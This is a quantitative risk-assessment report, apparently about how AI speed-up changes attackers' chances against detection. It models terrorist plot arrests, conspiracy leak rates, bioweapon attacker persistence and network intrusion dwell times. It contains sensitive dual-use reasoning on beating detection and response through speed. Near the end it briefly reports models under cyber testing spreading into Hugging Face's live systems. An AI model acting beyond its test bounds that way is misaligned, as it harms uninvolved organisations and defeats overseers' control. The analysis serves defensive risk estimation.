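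Early arrests have the opposite effect. Police may charge someone with supporting a terrorist organisation before his plans are specific enough to count as a plot. If 35 such people had each been three months into a real plot, there would be 63 arrests in 34.6 years of plotting, a hazard of 1.8 a year. Both numbers of missing plots are invented, though neither is unreasonable, and the hazards they produce differ almost threefold. START's newer PIRUS-Plots data set may narrow this range. It covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes from 1990 to 2021 and has a category for "nebulous" plots as well as successful, failed and foiled ones.

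Records of attacks alone, such as the Global Terrorism Database, are worse still. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, call the loss of plots to police action and other causes "plot attrition". They analysed jihadism in Europe and found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks. Adjusting for the capability of a country's security services did not solve the problem, so an assessor can't correct a list of attacks with a general measure of how good the police are. They concede that plot data also have limitations, but consider them the more complete measure.

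The share of recorded plots that are launched varies from place to place. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) reports that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. This means about 42% of the recorded plots were launched, twice the share in Kaplan's data. With a constant hazard, halving the plots' duration would raise that share to 59% if durations are exponentially distributed and 65% if they are fixed. European police may have been less successful at stopping plots, or the two data sets may differ in how developed a plan must be before it counts as a plot.

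### When some attackers are easier to catch

Even complete records would mix attackers who face very different risks. Statisticians use the term "unobserved heterogeneity" for differences that the data do not record. Ignoring these differences usually makes a shorter campaign look more valuable than it is.

Suppose half of all attackers are careless, with a hazard of 0.30 a month, and half are careful, with a hazard of 0.02. Each needs twelve months.

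| | Careless | Careful | All attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive twelve months | 3% | 79% | 41% |
| Survive six months | 17% | 89% | 53% |

Halving the duration raises survival from 41% to 53%, less than the 64% expected if everyone faced the same constant hazard. The gain is smaller because the police catch most of the careless attackers early, whatever the length of the campaign, and the careful ones who remain were already fairly safe. The average hazard among those still free therefore falls from 0.16 a month at the start to 0.03 after a year, although no individual's risk has changed.

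In reality, attackers will not fall into two neat types. A common way to describe a continuous spread is to multiply the average hazard h by a factor that differs between attackers and follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of θ. Averaging the survival probability over all attackers gives

S = (1 + θhT)^(−1/θ)

This formula has the same form as the one for durations that vary, with θ in place of the dispersion d, because survival depends only on the product of hazard and duration. As θ approaches zero, it becomes e^(−hT). If every campaign's duration is fixed and 20% of campaigns survive at full length, the effect of halving the duration depends on θ as follows.

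| Variance of hazards, θ | Survival after halving |
|---|---|
| 0 (all attackers alike) | 45% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 28% |

If both the hazards and the durations vary, and do so independently, the gain is smaller than either source of variation would produce alone.

Researchers cannot determine θ from the records, because each campaign ends only once. In the American Terrorism Study, success rates level off as planning gets longer. A wide spread of hazards would produce this pattern, but so could differences between types of attack. In Kaplan's data, the rate at which plots end rises over time, whereas a spread of hazards alone would make it fall. Either individual plots become considerably more dangerous for their members as they go on, or the rise results from excluding undeveloped plots from the data.

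Gruenewald and colleagues found direct evidence that unsuccessful plotters differ from attackers who kill. They compared unsuccessful jihadist plots with fatal attacks, leaving out the 2002 Beltway sniper shootings because they would have dominated the results. Two-thirds of the unsuccessful plots involved bombs, against 8% of the fatal attacks. In a separate comparison of offenders, 38% of unsuccessful plotters had previous arrests, compared with 20% of killers. The researchers doubt that the people police stop are the same kind of people as those who succeed. Changes in policing after 2001 may explain some of the differences, but an assessor should hesitate to apply a hazard estimated from unsuccessful plotters to successful ones.

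The difference matters most if careful attackers are also more competent. Suppose the careful half in the example has a technical success probability of 30% and the careless half 3%. Halving the campaign raises the average probability of success from 11.8% to 13.6%, a ratio of 1.14. Multiplying the average q by a survival probability based on a single hazard would give a ratio of 1.57. Nearly all the successful attacks come from people the police were unlikely to catch at either pace, so an estimate based mainly on arrested plotters can greatly overstate what those people would gain from speed.

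## Estimating defection and abandonment

Arrest records cover only part of the risk, because a campaign can also end when a member reveals it, deliberately or by accident, or when the people involved stop trying. The risk of defection grows with the number of people who know about the campaign and how long they must keep it secret. Abandonment depends mostly on how long each person was willing to try from the start, so it needs a different kind of model.

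### A leak rate for each person

The best-known model of defection comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which argues that thousands of people could not keep up a hoax such as a faked moon landing. The model assumes that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance, r, of leaking it in any year, that people leak independently, and that one leak ends the conspiracy. It leaves out discovery by outsiders.

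If M people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it within a year is 1 − (1 − r)^M. Grimes uses this as the hazard rate, which gives

chance of exposure by time T = 1 − exp(−T × (1 − (1 − r)^M))

For a group the size of a terrorist cell, the inner term is almost exactly rM, so the cumulative hazard is simply

H = rMT

Here MT is the number of person-years of secrecy that the campaign needs.

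The full formula is inaccurate for very large groups because it treats a yearly probability as a rate, which caps the hazard at 1 a year. In his 2021 follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes measured time in weeks. On that basis, a supposed cover-up by 2.1 million telecoms employees has a 95% chance of exposure within 20 weeks, compared with three years in the yearly version at practically the same leak rate. The discrepancy is negligible for small teams.

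Grimes also made a mistake that does matter for small teams. When a group's size changed over time, he multiplied the hazard at the end of the period by the length of the whole period. In his example of 5,000 conspirators who gradually die off, the chance that the secret had leaked rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016) include a complaint about a "basic mathematical flaw" and a note that statisticians have had survival models with time-varying risk since 1972. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the hazard over time. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

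An assessor needs the corrected version, which counts each member only for the time they belonged, for any campaign that recruits as it goes. A cell with two members for nine months and eight for the last three must keep its secret for a total of 3.5 person-years. Multiplying its final size by its full duration would give 8 person-years.

### Fitting the rate to exposed secrets

Grimes estimated r from three scandals in American government agencies. He assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by time T, when it came out. The hazard multiplied by T therefore equals ln 2, so r = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / T)^(1/M).

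| Secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest, and most of that gap comes from the numbers in the second column. They count the staff of whole institutions or departments, which Grimes deliberately chose to make the conspirators look better at keeping secrets. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the size of an institution is a very poor guide to how many of its people know a secret. Grimes mentions that only 28 FBI agents did the discredited hair analysis. With 28 people instead of 500, the FBI rate would be about 4,400 per million, or 0.44% a year.

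Hagen also objects that the sample makes leaks look too common, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. He adds that leaks often fail to end the activity they expose. At least three people had revealed parts of the surveillance before Edward Snowden produced documents that proved it. This objection matters less for attack campaigns, since police can act on a tip without convincing the public. He reports an argument by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. The FBI scientist, for example, revealed misconduct he had taken no part in.

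Even with perfect information about each case, a single exposure date gives a very imprecise estimate of the leak rate. If leaks occur at random, the 95% confidence interval from one case runs from about one twenty-seventh of Grimes's estimate to five times that estimate.

### Small teams and large ones

The table gives the chance that nobody defects, for a team of three and a team of 30. The last row uses the rate from the earlier two-year example, 0.05 a year for each member.

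| Leak rate per person per year | 3 people, two years | 3 people, one year | 30 people, two years | 30 people, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000245 (FBI case, 500 people) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.0044 (FBI case, 28 people) | 97% | 99% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.05 (invented) | 74% | 86% | 5% | 22% |

At Grimes's rates, defection is unlikely even in the large team, so finishing a year sooner barely improves its chance of keeping the secret. At a rate of 0.05, halving the time makes the large team more than four times as likely to keep its secret and raises the small team's chance by about a sixth.

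The true rate for violent plots is probably much closer to the bottom row. If only one in ten of the 28 arrests in Kaplan's data began with a member who talked, the hazard over 25.9 years of plotting would be 0.11 a year for each plot. For a three-person team, that is about 0.04 a year for each member, some 150 times Grimes's highest estimate. Plotters could plausibly leak more than civil servants, because talking may keep a plotter out of prison and save lives, while it may end an official's career. An assessor can therefore use Grimes's formula, but not with his estimates.

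Members of the same team also may not leak independently. They share a leader, a cause and often a family, so some teams are loyal throughout and others are not. Suppose half of all 30-person teams have a leak rate of 0.01 per member and half have 0.09. The average is still 0.05, but 28% of these teams would last two years and 40% would last one, so halving the time multiplies the chance by only 1.5. Dependence can also make a large team more dangerous to its members than the formula implies, since anyone who suspects that another member is about to inform has a reason to inform first.

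M has to include everyone who knows enough to expose the campaign, so it can exceed 1 even for a lone attacker. Righetti collects three estimates of how often lone actors leak information. In two of them, 21% and 26% revealed specific intentions or details, and in the third, 76% leaked something. If every leak ended the campaign, the 26% and 76% figures would correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.30 and 1.43 over a whole campaign. The estimates count the people who leaked but don't record when, so we can't use them to tell whether an attacker who finishes in half the time also leaks half as much.

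### Why giving up needs a different model

Persistence is how long an attacker keeps trying before giving up. Someone who has worked for a year is probably less likely to quit next month than someone who started last week, so a constant hazard of abandonment is implausible. People begin with different amounts of determination, money and free time. Those with little of these drop out early, and those who remain are mostly people who were always going to carry on for longer.

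Persistence is simpler to describe directly, as the share W(T) of attackers willing to keep trying for at least a time T. If the work takes T and nothing else interferes, the chance of finishing is W(T). A tool that speeds up the work by a factor of k raises that chance to W(T/k).

Righetti found that a power law fits most of the available estimates well:

W(T) = T^(−α), with T in months and at least 1

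His best guess for α is 1, so half of those still trying drop out each time the elapsed time doubles. Of the people who put in at least a month, a third would reach three months, a sixth would reach six and a twelfth would reach a year. The monthly hazard of giving up is α/T, so it falls from 1 after one month to 0.08 after twelve. A constant hazard that matched the drop-out between the first and third months would leave 0.2% of them still trying after a year, instead of 8%.

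With an α of 1, halving the length of the work doubles the share who finish, but the gain in percentage points is larger for shorter work. Cutting four months to two raises the share from 25% to 50%, while cutting twenty-four months to twelve raises it from 4% to 8%.

### How long people would keep trying

Nobody has measured how long would-be bioterrorists persist, so Righetti combined a survey with case histories. The survey comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), in which Williams, Righetti and colleagues questioned 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. Among other things, they asked what proportion of lone attackers would spend at least a given number of months developing a biological weapon. Righetti reports somewhat different medians in the main text and the appendix.

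| Share still trying after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, main text | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Survey, experts in appendix | 50% | 20% | 8% | |
| Survey, forecasters in appendix | 50% | 25% | 8% | |
| 13 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots | over 46% | over 38% | over 23% | over 8% |
| 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives | over 67% | over 33% | over 7% | over 7% |
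| Righetti's estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

The figures for real plots are minimums because many of the plots ended in arrest. A plotter arrested in the fourth month was willing to try for at least that long and might have continued for years. There are only 13 or 14 cases, so the later columns rest on very few people, and a figure of 7% can represent one plotter out of 14.

The survey respondents know far more about biology than about terrorists' determination. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 27 of the 46 experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long ordinary people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. In one dieting study, 71% of participants remained after three months and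 44% after six. He takes these figures as an upper limit on terrorists' persistence because their task is harder.

### Who would succeed, and when

Survey respondents also estimated how likely people are to synthesise an influenza virus after a given amount of effort, assuming a working laboratory and no police interference. For people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the median estimate was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combined these figures with the persistence estimates and found that people who spend at least six months on the effort account for about 85% of the predicted successes, and those who spend at least twelve account for 63%.

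A simplified calculation comes close to his result. The table below covers 10,000 graduates who have worked for at least a month, and uses an α of 1. It assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months, that each group has the success rate for the shortest time in its range, and that the rate stays at 7% after a year. The last column shows what would happen if a tool let everyone work twice as fast.

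| Willing to try for | People | Successes now | Successes at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 months | 3,333 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 3 months | 3,333 | 0 | 27 |
| 3 to 6 months | 1,667 | 13 | 58 |
| 6 to 12 months | 833 | 29 | 58 |
| 12 months or more | 833 | 58 | 58 |
| All | 10,000 | about 100 | about 200 |

At the original speed, 87% of successes come from people who invest six months or more, and 58% from those who invest a year. At double speed, successes double, and about 70% of the added successes come from people who would have given up within six months. The most persistent group gains nothing because, by assumption, it had already reached its highest success rate.

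Righetti concludes that an AI model would probably have to speed up novices substantially within a three-to-six-month window to make a large difference, which he calls a comparatively high threshold. In his example of a large difference, the share of science graduates who could make the virus rises from about 1% to 11%. Only 8% of those who start would work for a year. Even if all of them succeeded, the total would stay below 9%, so most of the increase would have to come from people who give up sooner.

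A tool could produce a smaller increase without being fast. Raising the success rate of people who persist for a year from 7% to 19% would also double the total, even if the tool helped no one else. An assessor who tested only whether novices succeed within six months would miss that effect.

The success rates deserve limited trust. Responses to the survey spanned several orders of magnitude, and a later exercise suggests that experts can be too optimistic about novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks, but the results were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. Experts have also underestimated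 the speed of AI progress. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, most respondents thought no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

### Bringing the work within reach

Righetti uses a hypothetical example to show how saving time increases the number of successes. Ten people would each spend a month on a weapon, but only two of them would spend three months. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. Three months allow three attempts and a 50% chance of success overall. Three independent attempts would give only 27%, so he evidently assumes that people learn from failure. The expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8. If AI lets everyone make three attempts in one month, it rises to 5. All 3.2 extra successes come from the eight people who would have quit after one month.

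The change can be much more abrupt if people tend to give up at about the same time, for instance because they have similar savings. Suppose that 10% of attackers quit before four months, 80% quit between four and six, and 10% would carry on for years. If the work takes eight months, 10% finish. Shortening it to six months makes no difference, because anyone who lasts six months also lasts eight, but shortening it to four raises the share who finish to 90%. With a constant hazard, every month saved would increase that share.

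This makes the gain hard to predict from the speed-up alone. A tool that saves a third of the time may not change how many people finish a two-year task, but it may make a six-month task short enough that most people would see it through.

Shortening a task has less effect on abandonment among patient attackers, by contrast, because few of them would give up anyway. Righetti mentions Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who operated for over fifteen years, and observes that people with that much persistence would become experts. States and well-funded groups may be similarly persistent. If 95% of such attackers would keep working for a year and 97% for six months, halving a one-year task lowers the share who give up only from 5% to 3%.

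They can still gain from spending less time at risk of arrest. If abandonment and arrest are independent, the chance of avoiding both until time T is W(T) × e^(−hT), where h must exclude abandonment because W(T) already counts it. For h, the table uses Kaplan's hazard of arrest, 0.09 a month.

| Attackers | Survive a twelve-month task | Survive a six-month task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical persistence (α = 1) | 2.8% | 9.7% | 3.4 |
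| Patient | 32% | 57% | 1.8 |

For typical attackers, better odds of persisting contribute a factor of 2 to the gain, and better odds of avoiding arrest contribute a factor of 1.7. For patient attackers, nearly all of the gain comes from avoiding arrest, but the gain in percentage points is more than three times as large as it is for typical attackers.

### Plots that people dropped

There is little direct evidence about abandoned plots, and some of it concerns attackers who changed their method without giving up violence. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, turned from biological weapons to sarin. Righetti suspects that many people drop biological weapons because easier options exist, such as conventional explosives. A count of abandoned biological plots would therefore include some that ended in a different attack. If a tool made biological work faster, some of these attackers might not switch.

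Righetti reports that one database lists 581 attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that 263 of them succeeded. These totals do not show how many of the other 318 were abandoned. He also warns that such databases probably miss unsuccessful attempts more often than successful ones.

Court records are especially likely to miss people who give up early, because police have less time to find them, even if they look equally hard for everyone. At Kaplan's hazard, someone who stops after one month has a 9% chance of being arrested in that time, while someone who plots for a year has a 66% chance and so would be nearly eight times as likely to appear in court records.

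Case histories therefore tend to overstate persistence, and the true share of people who quit in the first few months may be larger than Righetti's curve implies. But people who choose biological weapons may be more determined than the bombers and gunmen who make up most of the records. Righetti cites research finding that lone attackers who act autonomously plan for longer and seek more destructive weapons. His 90% range for α, from 0.5 to 1.55, reflects this uncertainty. Within that range, halving the time multiplies the share who persist to the end by between 1.4 and 2.9.

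## Applying the method to computer intrusions

The same calculation applies to an intruder in a computer network as to a plotter, but over hours or days instead of months. Few attackers give up in so short a time, so detection is the main risk. Detection also sets the attacker back less than an arrest would, because an intruder can often try again the day after a security team removes them.

### Defence by delay

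Lohn distinguishes two reasons for giving a network several layers of defence. In a blockade, the defender hopes every intruder will fail at some layer. In a delay strategy, the defender assumes each layer will eventually fail, and relies on them to delay the intruder until someone notices. For a delay strategy, the intruder's chance of getting past every layer unnoticed is again S = e^(−λτn), where λ is the detection rate, τ the time each layer takes and n the number of layers.

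If a company needs 48 hours on average to notice an intruder, λ is 1/48 per hour. If it has six layers and each takes the intruder eight hours, λτn is 1 and the intruder has a 37% chance of getting through. An intruder who works four times as fast needs only 12 hours and has a 78% chance. The company could lower that to 37% by quadrupling its detection rate or its number of layers, or by finding layers that take even the faster intruder eight hours each, though these remedies will not cost the same.

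Speeding up intruders weakens this kind of defence much more than adding intruders does. If N intruders try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − S)^N. To keep that chance at 5%, the defender needs a λτn of 3.0 against one intruder and 7.6 against a hundred. A hundredfold increase in intruders therefore requires about 2.5 times as many layers, the same increase needed against a single intruder who works 2.5 times as fast. Lohn adds that intruders often resemble one another and fail at the same defences, which makes large numbers of them even easier to defend against.

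The formula assumes that intruders cover their tracks, so the defender can notice only the attack on the current layer. Lohn also considers intruders who leave traces, which keep each broken layer detectable until the defender repairs it. The number of broken layers rises at first, then levels off when the defender repairs layers as fast as the intruder breaks them. The plateau equals the time needed to detect and repair a layer divided by the time needed to find and break one. If detection and repair take 48 hours and finding and breaking a layer takes eight, the intruder holds at most six layers, so a seventh should be enough. Defenders with enough layers can therefore keep out attackers who work faster than they do. These figures are averages, so a lucky intruder could still get through all seven.

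Traces make speed more valuable if discovering any one broken layer exposes the whole intrusion. The hazard then rises from 1/48 per hour at the first layer to 2/48 at the second and 6/48 at the sixth, which gives a cumulative hazard of 3.5 and a survival probability of 3%. Working four times as fast lowers the cumulative hazard to 0.875 and raises the survival probability to 42%.

Discovery also need not end an attack. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models attacks in which the defender sends the intruder back to the beginning or only to an earlier step. The table applies this idea to the six-layer company, with an intruder who covers his tracks and tries again immediately.

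| What discovery costs the intruder | Average time to get through | At four times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 82 hours | 14 hours |
| Progress on the current layer | 52 hours | 12 hours |

The faster intruder succeeds six times as often as the slower one if discovery wipes out all progress. If only the current layer is lost, it succeeds a little over four times as often, which is hardly more than the speed-up.

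Some intruders want to keep their access for later use. For them, Outkin and colleagues measure the share of time that an attack spends complete and ready. If the defender keeps finding intruders at the same rate λ and each discovery erases all the intruder's progress, that share equals S. The slower intruder in the example would be ready to strike 37% of the time and the faster one 78%.

### Estimating the hazard from dwell times

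The best public figures on how fast defenders find intruders are dwell times. The 14-day median that Zhang cites for 2025 comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's incident response business. If the hazard were constant, λ would be ln 2 / 14, or about 0.05 a day. The third column shows the dwell times that this hazard predicts. The last column uses a Weibull curve with the same median and a shape of 0.43, so its hazard falls steeply over time.

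| Dwell time | Recorded in 2025 | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 41.5% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 48.1% | 21.6% |
| 31 days to six months | 26.7% | 22.6% | 25.8% |
| More than six months | 11.6% | 0.01% | 12.4% |

The constant-hazard model predicts far too many intrusions of medium length and too few short or long ones. It predicts that 23% will last more than 30 days, when 38% did, and that about one in 8,000 will last more than six months, when more than one in nine did. The falling-hazard model's predictions are within two percentage points of the observed figures in every row.

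Much of the fall probably comes from mixing different kinds of intruder (unobserved heterogeneity) rather than from individual intruders becoming safer with time. Ransomware intrusions, in which the attacker encrypts a victim's data and demands payment, had a median dwell time of nine days. Espionage had a median of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. If the hazard were constant within each group, these medians would imply rates of 0.077 and 0.0057 a day, a nearly fourteenfold difference. Medians vary far less by region, from 12 days in the Americas to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

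Separating the types does not remove all of the misfit. A constant hazard with a median of nine days predicts that 10% of ransomware intrusions will last more than 30 days, but Mandiant recorded 22%. Ransomware groups and their victims evidently vary too.

An assessor can estimate the gain from a shorter intrusion from the recorded shares of intruders still undetected, without fitting a curve. Half were still undetected after 14 days and 58.5% after seven. Doing two weeks' work in one would therefore raise an average intruder's chance of finishing undetected from 50% to about 59%, compared with 71% under a constant hazard. Compressing six months' work into one month would raise the chance from 12% to 38%. Both estimates assume that the risk of detection depends on time spent in the network, and that a faster intruder produces no more detectable activity per day than a slower one.

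They also assume that the intruder wants to finish. In the online summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) contrasts criminal groups that aim for immediate impact with spies who aim to stay for as long as possible. Someone who wants to read a year of an organisation's email as it arrives can't do so in a week, and a fraudulent employee earns more the longer the job lasts. A faster tool may get these intruders inside sooner, but it won't shorten the period in which the victim could find them, because staying is part of their aim.

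### Ransom demands and missing cases

Dwell time includes cases where the victim finds out only because the attacker tells them. This happened in 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2025 and in 44% of its ransomware cases, usually through a ransom demand. Those intruders had completed their attack, so counting them as detected overstates the hazard of detection.

The competing-risks method corrects for this. With a median of nine days and constant rates, ransomware intrusions end at a total rate of 0.077 a day. Detection accounts for 56% of the endings, or 0.043 a day, and completion for 44%, or 0.034 a day. If these attackers worked twice as fast, the completion rate would double to 0.068 a day and the share reaching a ransom demand would rise from 44% to 61%. If every attack instead needed the same fixed time, halving that time would raise the share to 66%. The 61% figure is more plausible because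 the completed attacks were short, with a median of five days, compared with 12 for intrusions that victims discovered themselves and eight for those that an outside organisation reported.

All of these estimates rest on few cases. The published percentages for ransomware are consistent with a total of just 27 intrusions. If that is the total, the 95% confidence interval for the 44% figure would run from about 27% to 63%.

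The cases also overrepresent serious intrusions, because those are the ones for which companies call in outside investigators. An intruder whom automatic tools or the company's own staff remove within minutes rarely becomes a case. If three such failures occurred for every ransomware intrusion in the data, only 11% of attempts would reach a ransom demand, and doubling the pace would raise that to 20%.

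Undiscovered intrusions are also missing from the record, which matters more for espionage than for ransomware. If there were 20 undiscovered intrusions for every 100 on record, and each lasted more than 30 days, the share lasting that long would rise from 38% to 49%.

The start of an intrusion is also hard to date. Dwell time runs from the first evidence of the intruder, so it leaves out the preparation before entry, and that evidence may no longer exist. In the short executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), cases involving one stealthy program averaged 393 days of dwell time, while companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. Investigators who lack logs from the first ten months may never learn when or how the intruder got in.

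Median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, before rising to 14. The fall could have happened because defenders found intruders sooner or because attackers made their ransom demands sooner. An assessor needs to know how the victims found out before treating a shorter median as evidence that detection has improved.

### The time defenders need to respond

Detecting an intruder does not stop the attack. Someone has to confirm that the alert is real, work out what the intruder controls and shut off the access. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* adds this delay to the model. In *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), an attack causes harm at a constant rate α, the defender detects it at a constant rate γ, and the response then takes a time M:

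probability of prevention = γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αM)

The first factor is the chance that detection comes before the harm. The second is the chance that no harm then occurs before the response is complete. We can multiply them because, at a constant rate, an attack that has caused no harm so far is just as likely to cause it in the next hour as it was in the first.

With α at 0.02 a second and γ at 0.10, the defender prevents 83% of attacks if the response is immediate and 46% if it takes 30 seconds. Faster detection can recover only part of this loss, because as γ grows, the first factor approaches 1 and the probability of prevention approaches e^(−αM), which is 55% for a 30-second response.

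The next table applies the formula to the ransomware rates estimated above, α = 0.034 and γ = 0.043 per day. The calculation uses an invented response time of one day for defenders.

| Pace of the attack | Defenders as now | Detection ten times as fast | Response ten times as fast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 54% | 90% | 56% | 92% |
| Ten times as fast | 8% | 40% | 11% | 54% |
| A hundred times as fast | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 8% |

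At the recorded pace, an attack left alone would need 29 days on average, so a one-day response takes up little of that time and nearly all the benefit comes from detecting intruders sooner. At a hundred times that pace, the average attack takes seven hours, much less time than the response. Detecting intruders ten times as fast then prevents fewer than one attack in 200, and even instant detection would prevent only 3%. At this pace, a faster response helps more than faster detection, though neither achieves much without the other. If attackers become ten times as fast as recorded and defenders speed up both detection and response tenfold, defenders again prevent 54% of attacks, the same share as at the recorded pace.

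The limit is sharper if every attack takes the same fixed time T. Detection then helps only if it comes at least M before the end, so the attacker is really at risk for T − M:

S = e^(−γ(T − M)) if T is longer than M, and 100% otherwise

Suppose that the company with six layers needs eight hours to respond. The slower intruder is at risk for 40 of his 48 hours and has a 43% chance of success. The intruder who is four times as fast is at risk for only four of his 12 hours and has a 92% chance, compared with 78% if the company could respond at once. The fourfold increase in speed therefore reduces the cumulative hazard by a factor of ten. An intruder six times as fast would finish in eight hours, so even immediate detection would not stop him.

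An automatic response would shorten M, but it would also act on false alarms. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the example of a checker that accepts 90% of correct findings and 1% of incorrect ones. If only 1% of the findings it receives are correct, fewer than half of those it accepts will be correct. A company whose alerts were that unreliable would cut off more legitimate users than intruders, which is why many responses wait for a person. The formula leaves out any harm from the response itself. It also assumes that a completed response always works and that the speed of the attack and the speed of detection are independent. If hurried intruders are easier to notice, γ would rise along with α and the attacker would lose some of the advantage.

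Repairing software flaws involves a similar delay. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the release of a repair in 2018, but an estimated seven days before it in 2025. When attacks come first, installing repairs faster can protect only later victims.

### How far AI shortens intrusions

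Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and pass the access to other groups, which carry out the ransomware attack. The median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's explanation, which does not involve AI, is that the first group used to sell its access on underground markets and now usually works directly for the second, often installing the second group's software during the break-in.

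The hand-off became more than 1,300 times faster, but it had taken only about eight hours before. At the ransomware detection rate of 0.043 a day, saving eight hours lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.014 and makes a completed attack only 1.4% more likely. The gain could be much larger against a victim whose staff used to remove minor infections within a few hours, because intruders were most likely to be caught in those hours. A 22-second hand-off also doesn't mean that the second group strikes at once. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the second group's earliest activity came about 70 minutes after the first infection.

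Attackers used AI in 2025, mostly for reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malicious software. Kutscher still does not count 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the great majority to human and systemic failures. Much of the work that AI helped with happens before attackers enter a system, when the victim has little chance of noticing anything. Doing that work faster shortens the campaign but does little to lower the risk of detection, as with the quiet group that planned four times as fast. It may, however, let the same attackers pursue more targets.

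AI that works inside the victim's network would lower the hazard more. Mandiant found an early example, a credential-stealing program that used AI tools already installed on victims' machines to search for useful files. Mandiant did not report how much time this saved.

The time from entry to ransom demand rose slightly in 2025, when it should have fallen if AI had greatly accelerated attacks. Across all of Mandiant's cases in which the attacker informed the victim, the median was seven days in 2025, compared with five in 2024. The share of ransomware intrusions that came to light within a week fell from 56.5% to 48.1%. With so few cases, both changes could be due to chance. The data end in December 2025, so they can't reflect any effect of the much stronger models of 2026.

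Most of the later evidence is about what models can do, not how fast they do it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% to 50% over two years. In another test, models had to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases. These results are evidence about the technical success probability, q. A model that completes a task alone may well be faster than a person, but k can't be estimated from a success rate.

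In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of its models when the test accidentally spread into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to accounts by the two companies that Siddik reviews. The models carried out thousands of actions across the two organisations. We cannot tell from that number alone whether they acted faster than the defenders could respond, since more actions also leave more traces to find. If each action carries its own risk of detection, a model that needs many more actions than a skilled person could lose much of what it gains from speed.

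Siddik notes that investigators in the same incident used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours. Reconstruction is part of the response time M, so speeding it up directly helps defenders against faster attackers. But Hugging Face found that the safety filters on commercial models blocked the analysis of real attack commands, because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. If such a block extended a one-day response to two days, the maximum share that perfect detection could prevent would fall from 71% to 51% for ransomware attacks at ten times the recorded pace.

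Defenders appear to have begun improving before then, whether or not AI helped. Organisations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before, and the median time they took fell from ten days to nine. In ransomware cases, the share that victims discovered themselves rose from 30% to 41%, though that again rests on a few dozen incidents. Warnings from outsiders, such as the police or security companies, came after a median of 25 days, up from 11. Mandiant links the longer dwell times of 2025 to espionage and North Korean workers, so the outsiders' warnings may have come later only because the intruders were better hidden.

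## Putting the result into a risk estimate and testing it

To turn a survival probability into a risk estimate, an assessor combines it with the number of attackers, their technical ability and the harm they could do. For one type of attacker, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = N × q × S × D

where N is the number of campaigns that begin in the year and D is the average harm from a successful attack. Shortening a campaign mainly raises S. It can also raise N, because a group that finishes sooner can start again sooner, and D, if the attacker spends the saved time on a bigger attack.

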